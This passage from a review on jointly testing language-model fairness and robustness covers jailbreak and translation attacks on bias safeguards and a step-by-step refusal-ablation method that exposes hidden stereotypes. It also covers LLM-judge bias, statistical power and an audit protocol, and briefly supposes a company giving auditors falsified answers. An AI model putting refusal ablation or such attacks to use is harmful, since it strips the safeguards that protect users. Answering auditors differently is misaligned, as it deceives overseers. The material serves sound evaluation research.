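$$\text{robustness} = 1 - S - C, \qquad \text{fairness} = 1 - |S - C|,$$

and average them to get a safety score. "Robustness" here is the share of answers that avoid generalizing about a group, even when nobody has attacked the prompt. The average simplifies to

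$$\text{safety} = 1 - \max(S, C).$$

Because the models rarely gave counter-stereotypes, the safety score is close to one minus the share of stereotypes. Refusals and balanced answers also count equally, so a model that refused everything would score 1.

Cantini and colleagues attacked a model only in categories where it had scored at least 0.5 on the basic prompts. The final score for each of those categories is the lowest that any attack produced, and the other categories keep their original scores.

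| Model | Safety, basic prompts | Categories attacked | Final safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.64 | 8 of 10 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 8 of 10 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.57 | 6 of 10 | 0.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.51 | 6 of 10 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 6 of 10 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0 of 10 | 0.20 |

All ten models ended below 0.5, but their final scores don't rank them reliably. Gemma 2 27B finished below GPT-4o mini, which faced no attacks because it had failed every category at the start. Each category also has only 20 basic prompts, so taking the lowest of several scores picks up some chance dips. Neither problem explains why Gemma 2 27B, which started level with Phi-4, ended with a third of Phi-4's score.

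Newer models tended to be safer than their predecessors on the basic prompts, but in several families they were more vulnerable to attack. Cantini and colleagues suggest that better instruction-following also helps attacks succeed, because a more capable model can decode disguised text and stay in a fictional role. Resistance to stereotypes and to attacks is therefore worth measuring separately in each new version.

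The grading adds some uncertainty. DeepSeek V3 labeled 87% of 800 control answers correctly, but the researchers wrote those answers themselves, partly from set phrases, and real answers are probably harder to label. *BiasScope* (2026) found that even powerful models make many grading errors on a test designed to expose their biases.

### Do refusals hide bias?

In BBQ, FLEX and CLEAR-Bias, a model that declines to choose between groups gets full marks. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring gives a false sense of fairness, because safety training may teach a model to withhold a preference without removing it. The paper cites a finding that GPT-4 declined to choose on 98% of BBQ questions.

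Researchers switched off refusals in ten open models to find out what the refusals hide. Their method changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text.

1. Run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and average the activations for each set.
2. Subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference, $r$, is roughly the direction in which activations move when the model is about to refuse.
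3. While the model answers a new question, either subtract $r$ from the activations at one layer or remove the part of every layer's activations that lies along $r$.

Removing the part of each activation $x$ that lies along $r$ means replacing $x$ with $x - \hat r \hat r^{\top} x$, where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1. For example, if $x$ is $(3, 4)$ and $\hat r$ is $(1, 0)$, the result is $(0, 4)$.

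Himelstein and colleagues then put 4,800 questions to each model. Each question listed ten groups from one demographic category, such as nationality or religion, and asked which was most likely to fit a positive, negative or neutral description. Qwen-14B gave usable answers to 12.9% of the questions without the intervention and 94.3% with it. Its answers with the intervention were heavily skewed, disproportionately linking Muslims with terrorism and choosing overweight people for most of the negative descriptions. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B named Americans as strong job candidates 810% more often than an even split would imply, or about 91% of the time instead of 10%.

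The 94.3% figure counts a question as answered if any of 20 attempts worked, so it overstates how reliably the intervention works. The skew is the more important result, but the intervention might create a preference rather than reveal one. Himelstein and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that it reveals one. The requests used to calculate $r$ contained nothing about social groups. In a Llama 2 model, the activations for preferred and rejected answers formed separate clusters even without the intervention. And BBQ bias scores for Llama 3.1 8B barely changed when the intervention was applied.

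The last check is weaker than it looks. The intervention reduced refusals on BBQ only from 73% to 69%, and the scores cannot change much when so few answers do. The clusters are better evidence that the associations exist in the model before the intervention.

Himelstein and colleagues also criticize the use of jailbreaks to look for hidden bias. They ran the same automated attack twice, with the same training data and on the same models, and the two runs produced clearly different patterns of group preferences. If the preferences had come only from the model, the patterns should have matched. Some of the bias that FLEX and CLEAR-Bias measure may therefore come from the hostile prompt. This matters more to a researcher studying what a model has learned than to a company worried about what its chatbot might say, since the company is responsible for the answer either way.

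Hidden preferences harm people only if they affect ordinary use. A model is right to refuse when a user asks which religion produces the most criminals, but the same association could influence its summary of a job application, where it has no reason to refuse. Himelstein and colleagues raise this possibility but don't test it. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) makes a related criticism of tests built from fixed templates. These tests have little variety, don't resemble real conversations, and make it hard to tell whether a model is describing a stereotype or applying it.

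### Languages and dialects

CLEAR-Bias provides the clearest evidence that safeguards against bias fail more often in some languages. Translation was the most effective of its seven attacks, cutting safety scores by 34% on average. Translation into Scottish Gaelic cut them by 48%, compared with 29% for Slovene and 26% for Macedonian. Users who write in Gaelic can get these results without knowing any tricks, so for them the weaker safeguards are a fairness problem as well as a security problem.

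Poor comprehension could explain some of the drop. Cantini and colleagues excluded attacks when more than a third of a model's apparent refusals were misunderstandings, which removed three small models from the translation results. That check would miss a confused model that picked an option anyway. But guessing between two options would give a safety score of about 0.5, and a 48% cut would lower even a starting score of 0.9 to 0.47. So the Gaelic answers were, on average, more stereotyped than guesses would be. The 800 control answers came from the untranslated prompts, so they don't show how well DeepSeek V3 grades answers in Gaelic.

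Translating a bias test can distort its results. *BanglaBBQ* (2026), a version of BBQ for Bangladesh, reports that models in a pilot almost never chose the literal Bangla translation of "unknown", and the final version uses "not enough information" instead. With the literal translation, models would have had very low accuracy on ambiguous questions, and a tester might have attributed this to prejudice rather than awkward wording.

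The evidence on dialects covers comprehension but not safeguards. HELM showed that models predict African American English less well than White English, but this result does not show whether a hostile prompt in African American English is more likely to succeed.

### What developers report

Developers publish system cards for most major models, describing each model's abilities and safety test results. The 2026 cards from OpenAI and Anthropic cover both bias and attacks, but mostly under different headings.

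OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has a short section on bias with a single evaluation, of first-person fairness, which means fairness to the person using the chatbot. To test for jailbreaks, OpenAI says in its card for GPT-5.2 that it inserts known jailbreaks into requests for forbidden content and uses automated graders to check the answers against its content policies. Such a test can show that an attack produced a forbidden answer, but it doesn't compare the answers that different groups receive. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Fair answers may not have become equally robust, because in CLEAR-Bias overall safety and resistance to attack often moved in opposite directions from one model version to the next.

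Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 groups bias with user wellbeing and compliance with Anthropic's usage policy. It reports performance similar to earlier models and very few refusals of harmless requests, and it covers attacks on the models as agents separately. Anthropic reports mixed results for Mythos 5.1 compared with Mythos 5 on the same group of tests, and separately says it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. These headline results don't show whether a model that passes the bias tests would still pass them under a jailbreak.

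Multilingual tests are also often separate from bias tests. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI translated a difficult set of expert questions to see whether accuracy fell in other languages, and reported results on BBQ, a bias benchmark, in a different section.

Outside researchers may also be testing a different system from the one the public uses. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt, the text that the company places before every conversation. A researcher who queries the model without those instructions could therefore get worse results than a user of the website. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, propose a "Fairness Card" that would make such differences visible. Their example, for the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, records the date, exact version and system prompt, and notes that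 they tested only the model's weights. It also rules out using the results to make claims about hiring, credit or other versions of Qwen.

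## How should a joint assessment be designed and read?

A gap between two groups' test results can arise because the model treats them differently. It can also arise because the model's answers are unstable, the sample is small, the attack works better on one group, or the grader is biased. Much of the work in designing a joint assessment is ruling out these other explanations.

### Bias or instability?

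The flip rate is the share of decisions that change when a tester changes a feature that should be irrelevant. Language models often give different answers to the same input, so the flip rate is evidence of bias only if the model's answer stays the same when the input is repeated unchanged.

In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) tested 18 language models on 3,000 transcripts of real customer service calls. The models answered yes-or-no questions that companies use to rate their staff, such as whether the agent had resolved the customer's problem. The researchers then altered details that should not affect the answer, such as the agent's name or a note about earlier coaching. They also ran the unaltered transcripts again to get a baseline. The table shows results for two of the models.

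| Model | Verdicts changed after alterations | Verdicts changed with no alteration | Estimated share due to the alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.41% | 1.33% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.88% | 9.00% | 2.3% |

The last column comes from a simple model. Suppose the alterations change a share $d$ of the verdicts, and chance independently changes a share $b$. A verdict comes out different if one of these happens without the other, so the flip rate is

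$$f = d(1-b) + b(1-d), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad d = \frac{f-b}{1-2b}.$$

DeepSeek-R1 changed twice as many verdicts as Claude 4 Sonnet, but it would have changed most of them even without the irrelevant details. If its true baseline, the rate at which it changes verdicts without those details, were 2 points higher, the baseline would account for all of its changes. Claude 4 Sonnet's baseline would have to be four times as high to do the same. Claude 4 Sonnet's results are therefore the clearer evidence that a model responds to irrelevant details, even though its flip rate is lower.

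The calculation depends on a reliable baseline. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues don't say how many times they ran each transcript. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to 0 for most models but to 1 for the GPT-5 family, so the baselines aren't fully comparable. Independence is also doubtful, because chance and irrelevant details are both most likely to change close verdicts.

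The 5.41% averages 13 kinds of alteration, only four of which concern the agent's gender, ethnicity, religion or disability, so it is also not a rate of discrimination against protected groups. Across all the models, old coaching notes changed 16.44% of verdicts, and the agent's gender changed 6.78%. Claude 4 Sonnet may also have had an advantage, because the researchers used it to check that altered transcripts kept their meaning and discarded those that failed. This could have removed some of the alterations it was most sensitive to.

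### Controls for rewording

Running the same text again doesn't measure how a model reacts to a change of wording. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed 0.00% of its verdicts when it was given the same text again and 10.57% when the text was altered. Random variation between runs can't explain those changes, but the model might change as many verdicts after a trivial rewording, such as replacing "hello" with "hi".

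A better control is an edit of the same size that is unrelated to any group. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) compares each swapped name with 20 random word changes of equal length in the same part of the text, and treats a "win rate" above 55% as a sign of targeted bias. However, the published formula counts a case as a win only if the name swap changed the decision, so a model that changed 10% of its decisions could never reach 55%, however biased those changes were. Reporting the flip rates for names and random words side by side seems simpler.

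Each model also needs its own baseline for how much its results vary between runs. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), two runs of 14 models on the same 294 questions differed in 5.37% of cases, with individual models ranging from 0% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) to 10.9% (DeepSeek V4 Flash). Technical settings such as batch size can also affect results. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* found that processing questions in batches of 16 instead of 64 changed up to 3.0% of the smallest model's choices.

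A rough baseline is enough when the effect is large. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) reran its baselines on BBQ and found an average drift of 1.7 points, while the attempts to influence the models moved their choices by 17.7 points, about ten times as much.

A flip rate also doesn't show the direction of the changes. Suppose changing an agent's name from a man's to a woman's reverses 54 of 1,000 verdicts. If 27 become harsher and 27 become more lenient, the model is erratic but doesn't favour either sex overall. McNemar's test checks whether the split is more uneven than chance would usually produce, which for 54 changes means about 35 to 19 or more uneven. Huang and Zhang (2026) make a similar point in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* about models that change their answers when a user objects, because a single flip rate counts both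 corrected mistakes and abandoned correct answers.

### How many people does a test need?

Suppose a tester measures accuracy on $n$ people in each of two groups, and the true accuracy is close to $p$ in both. The measured gap varies from sample to sample, with a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

By convention, a gap is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens only 5% of the time when the groups are truly equal. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all samples would fall short of that line. To have an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power), the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. For a gap $G$ of 5 points at an accuracy near 50%, that gives

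$$n = \frac{2p(1-p)\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{G^2} = \frac{0.5 \times 7.85}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}570 \text{ people per group.}$$

At 90% accuracy, the same calculation gives about 565 people per group. A model might well be 90% accurate on clean data and 50% accurate under attack, so a test set large enough for the clean comparison can be much too small for the attacked one. Adding people to the larger group helps only up to a point, because even with unlimited data on the majority, the tester would need about 785 people from the minority for the comparison at 50% accuracy.

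Testing for equal opportunity requires more data because it uses only people who deserve the favourable decision. If one person in five does, each group needs 7,850 people to include 1,570 of them. *KAISEN* (2026), which covers models that predict patients' medical risks, estimates that detecting a 5-point equal opportunity difference requires roughly 8,000 patients per group. None of the 78 subgroups in its benchmark was that large, and the median had 308 patients. With two groups of 308 and an accuracy near 50%, a tester would detect a true 5-point gap only about a quarter of the time. Finding no significant difference in such a test is therefore very weak evidence that the model is fair.

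### Gaps that chance creates

Small samples can also produce gaps that don't exist. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images in each of its ten classes. Suppose a model's true robust accuracy is 50% on every class. Each measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/1000}$, or 1.58 points. Among ten draws from a bell curve, the highest is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the centre and the lowest 1.54 below it. The expected gap between the best and worst class is therefore

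$$2 \times 1.54 \times 1.58 \approx 4.9 \text{ points},$$

although every class is equally hard. In one test in 20, the gap would be larger than about 7 points.

Xu and colleagues found a 48.4-point gap between cats and cars, which is far too large to be chance. Smaller gaps may be chance, so they need more care. *Two-Face*, an audit of face services, found that Amazon and Microsoft had a 1-point gap in gender accuracy between the best-served and worst-served of four groups on the original photographs. With 400 photographs per group and a true accuracy of 99% in each, chance alone would produce a gap of about 1 point.

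*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) proves that several common measures of disparity between groups, including the largest difference and the variance, overstate the true disparity on average. It warns that developers who rely on them may sacrifice more accuracy than necessary to close gaps that are partly noise.

The problem grows when auditors look at combinations of attributes. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 groups. With 8,000 people spread evenly, each group has 200, and the expected gap between the highest and lowest measured accuracy is about 15 points even when every group's true accuracy is 50%. Real populations aren't spread evenly, and the smallest combination in *KAISEN*, Black patients without insurance, had 30 people.

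Some groups are too small for a test to detect a disadvantage. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how uneven a group's results must be, given its size, to be statistically significant. For example, if a lender rejects half of all applicants, it would reject all four members of a group by chance 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff for significance. For a group of five, the chance is 3%, so a test could detect a disadvantage.

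Running many comparisons also produces many false alarms. *When Names Change Verdicts* ran 330 tests, and at the usual 5% level about 16 would be significant even if no model were biased. The paper applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings to 5%. An auditor who can't collect more data on a small group should still publish its result with a margin of error and say that the test was inconclusive.

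### Was the attack strong enough?

A weak attack overstates robust accuracy, and if it misses more vulnerable people in one group than in the other, it also distorts the gap between them. Let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the shares of each group whose correct decisions an attacker could overturn but this attack did not. Then

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} + (m_A - m_B).$$

In the first example below, a weak attack invents a gap. In the second, it hides one.

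| Example | True robust accuracy, A and B | Missed by the attack, A and B | Measured robust accuracy, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented gap | 40%, 40% | 5%, 20% | 45%, 60% |
| Hidden gap | 50%, 30% | 0%, 20% | 50%, 50% |

The first step is to strengthen the attack with more steps and restarts until the results stop changing in every group. If doubling the number of steps lowers robust accuracy by 0.2 points in group A and by 4 points in group B, the estimate has nearly converged for group A but not for group B, so the gap between them isn't settled. Average robust accuracy could still look almost stable if group B is small.

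A second check is to remove the perturbation budget. An attacker who can turn any input into any other can always cause an error, unless the model gives everyone the same answer. If accuracy in one group stays at 20% even after the budget is removed, the attack is failing on that group for technical reasons, such as the rounded gradients that Croce and Hein identified. Testers can also guard against this problem by adding an attack that doesn't use gradients and keeping the worst result for each person.

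These checks show whether an attack worked as intended, but not whether it was the right attack to use. A strong attack on accuracy can leave a fairness gap unchanged, as the bank example showed, so a joint assessment also needs an attack designed to widen the gap. The choice of attack also matters for language models. Huang and Zhang tested eleven of them with two kinds of objection, one that stated the opposite answer and one that only challenged the original. The models' rankings under the two kinds were almost unrelated, so a single score under pressure would depend heavily on which kind the tester used.

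### Realistic changes to records

On tabular data, a strong attack can be meaningless if it changes values that a real attacker couldn't. Rivas and Frank's attacker could alter a person's age, which a lender can check against an identity document. A tester can avoid this by deciding whether the attacker can change each column, and in which direction, and by recalculating any column that depends on others. If an applicant exaggerates their income, their debt-to-income ratio has to fall too.

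Fairness tests have a similar problem, since a tester who changes a person's sex must decide whether to change their occupation too, and the data can't always settle this. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used causal graphs, which show which attributes influence others. An algorithm inferred a graph from the Adult Income dataset but couldn't tell whether gender influences occupation or the reverse, because both fit the data equally well. Monjezi and colleagues generated a new dataset from each version of the graph, discarded records that looked unlike any real ones, and trained models on both datasets.

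In one version, leaving out attributes such as working hours and marital status raised the equal opportunity difference by up to 0.15, while in the other, leaving out attributes always lowered it. Across six tasks, two well-known repairs that adjust a trained model's decisions also failed in most cases when the data changed slightly. A repair that works on one dataset therefore needs to be tested again when the population changes, even if the model has not.

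### When group labels are missing

Many organisations don't record their customers' ethnicity, so auditors estimate it, for example from names and addresses. Random errors in these estimates make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose a model's accuracy is 80% in group A and 60% in group B, the groups are the same size, and 10% of the labels in each are wrong. The measured accuracy is then 78% for people labelled A and 62% for people labelled B, so the 20-point gap appears as 16 points.

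Errors in estimating people's group membership are more dangerous when they are related to the model's own mistakes. Suppose a lender misjudges 20 of 100 people in each group, so its accuracy is 80% for both. The lender's model and the auditor's estimate of group membership both rely on addresses. Ten of the misjudged people in group A live in areas where most residents belong to group B, so the auditor labels them as B. Accuracy is now 89% among the people labelled A and 73% among those labelled B, a 16-point gap caused entirely by the labelling errors.

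*De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) studies audits that use each person's probability of belonging to a group. It finds that the error in the estimated disparity can be substantial when the average probabilities differ from the true group proportions, and that the result depends on how errors in the model and in the group estimates are related. It recommends recalculating the disparity under a range of assumptions about how accurate the probabilities are. If a gap remains only under the most favourable assumption, the auditor needs real labels for at least a sample.

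### Language models as judges

Testers often use one language model to grade another's answers, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of them. If the grading model is biased, it can create a gap between groups that the tested model doesn't have. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 5% of neutral answers about men and 15% of neutral answers about women as stereotyped. A model that never stereotypes anyone would then appear to stereotype women 10 percentage points more often than men.

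Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 18 judges for 12 kinds of bias, including gender and race. Each judge chose between two answers, one of which people had rated better. The researchers then added a phrase such as "I am a woman" to the better answer and measured the share of the judge's correct choices that became wrong. For race, this share ranged from 12.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 55.0% for a scoring model of the kind developers use to train chatbots.

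Accuracy on unaltered answers was a poor predictor of robustness to bias. Two of these scoring models, both built on Llama 3.1 8B, chose the better answer about 83% of the time. But when the researchers introduced the various biases, one reversed 11.4% of its correct choices and the other reversed 23.3%.

The gender and race figures probably include some instability. The researchers added the phrase to only one of the two answers, so a judge that dislikes any irrelevant opening would also do badly. The direction of the changes also helps separate systematic effects from instability. Under all 12 biases together, GPT-3.5 Turbo made 1,087 correct choices wrong and 118 wrong choices correct, a clearly systematic effect. The more stable of the two scoring models made 288 correct choices wrong and 243 wrong choices correct, a difference that could be due to chance (McNemar's test, p = 0.056).

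When a model is asked directly whether something is fair, its answer can depend on the pronouns and gender markers in the text. Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, had nine models label sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard" as fair or unfair, each in 27 versions that varied these features. The most accurate model, Grok 4 Fast, was 19.6% more likely to label a sentence fair if it was about a single non-binary person in the third person, and 22.9% more likely to label it unfair if it addressed a group of men.

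Attacks make the judges in a joint test less reliable. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) added noise to passages without changing their meaning and found that some of the judges' verdicts changed from neutral to biased, and others from biased to neutral. If an attack produces garbled answers, a higher bias score might reflect the judge's errors rather than bias in the model.

A tester can check the judge's accuracy by having people grade a sample of clean and attacked answers from each group without seeing the judge's verdicts. If the judge errs about 10% of the time, 140 answers for each combination of group and condition give a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Two groups require 560 answers in all.

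### A protocol

These checks fit into a procedure that an organisation could follow for any model.

1. **Choose the harm, the groups and the attacker.** A lender worried about refusing people who would repay should compare true-positive rates. Its likeliest attacker is an applicant who exaggerates their income, who can raise only their own score.
2. **Fix the limits.** Before seeing any results, write down the largest acceptable gap, the lowest acceptable rate for any group, the comparisons to be made and the number of people they require.
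3. **Measure the baseline.** Run unchanged inputs again, and make irrelevant edits of the same size as the ones that matter.
4. **Test every group on clean and attacked data.** Use one attack on accuracy and one that aims to widen the gap, and strengthen both until each group's results settle.
5. **Report the underlying counts.** For each group and condition, publish four counts: the people tested, those who deserved the favourable decision, those who deserved it and got it, and those who got it without deserving it.
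6. **Repeat everything after every repair.** This includes security repairs, and the tests should use data that nobody used to choose the repair.

Readers can use the counts to calculate the usual group fairness measures, including approval rates and false-positive rates, and see which group each gap favours. After Rivas and Frank limited the parity gap, for example, the equal opportunity difference reversed to favour women, and a report that gave only the parity gap would not have shown this. Setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group prevents the developer from closing a gap by making one group worse off.

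Limits are easier to choose when they are stated as numbers of people rather than percentages. If 2,000 creditworthy people from group B apply each year, a 5-point equal opportunity difference means about 100 extra wrongful refusals. A lender can decide whether it would defend that figure in public. The EU AI Act's high-risk rules will require developers to test against thresholds they set in advance.

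Assessors should compare the confidence interval of a measured gap with the limit. The bank from the opening section approved 54 of 60 creditworthy applicants in group A and 16 of 20 in group B. The difference is 10 points, but the 95% interval runs from about −9 to 29, so the bank can't conclude that there is any gap. With 20 times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would be 5.7 to 14.3 points. The model would then fail a 5-point limit and pass a 15-point limit, but the result would be inconclusive for a 10-point limit.

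Leaving some results open is better than forcing a verdict. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) repeated fairness audits with different numerical settings, which should not affect the verdicts. Six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval contained the 0.05 limit changed, while none of the 43 whose interval excluded it changed. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers made the comparison after seeing the results and many verdicts share the same records.

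Reports should count people rather than records, because two visits by the same person give less information than visits by two people. In one of the same paper's comparisons of true-positive rates by race, the 43 hospital visits in one group and 31 in the other came from only 38 and 24 patients.

An auditor with limited access can also collect data gradually. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) tests, as the model's answers arrive, whether a gap exceeds a preset tolerance instead of whether it is exactly zero. The tolerance matters because, with enough data, even a trivial difference between almost any two groups becomes statistically significant.

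A company might give outside auditors different answers from those it gives the public. Ajarra and Basu (2026) prove in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* that an auditor can still estimate the fairness gap, with some extra queries, if the company falsifies each answer with a probability below one half. An auditor could also send some queries through ordinary customer accounts and compare the results.

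### What practitioners do

For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues interviewed 22 data scientists, programmers, designers, testers and others who build AI systems at a large South American software company. The interviewees worked on four projects, including translating sign language into text and recognising faces. The researchers found that fairness testing was mostly improvised, with teams repeatedly testing and adjusting their systems without formal guidelines.

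Some of this work resembles the protocol. Participants tried to include people of different skin tones, ethnicities and physical abilities, and one warned that accuracy can hide poor performance when the data are unbalanced. They also altered the clothing, lighting and noise in images, much as a robustness tester would. But the three aims that the researchers identified (to include diverse people, check that models behave consistently, and balance the data) did not involve an attacker. Several participants said they had not thoroughly tested how their models would react to extreme changes, such as large differences in lighting.

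The work was also organised differently. Data scientists and programmers, who build the models, did most of the checking, and dedicated testers had a limited role. Participants blamed deadlines, scarce data on underrepresented groups and a lack of suitable tools and metrics. One said that pressure for quick results had kept the team from investigating bias in depth. The complaint about tools fits the earlier finding that researchers could install and operate only five of 41 fairness-testing tools within two hours.

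The interviews took place in 2024 at one company and lasted 15 to 25 minutes each, so they can't show how common these habits are. They suggest that the full protocol would be a big change for many teams. Splitting existing results by group would be the easiest part to adopt. A team that already tests its face recognition system on darkened and noisy images only has to count the errors separately for each skin tone, provided it has enough images of each. Setting limits in advance also takes little work, and a team under pressure to release then has to explain any decision to ignore them.
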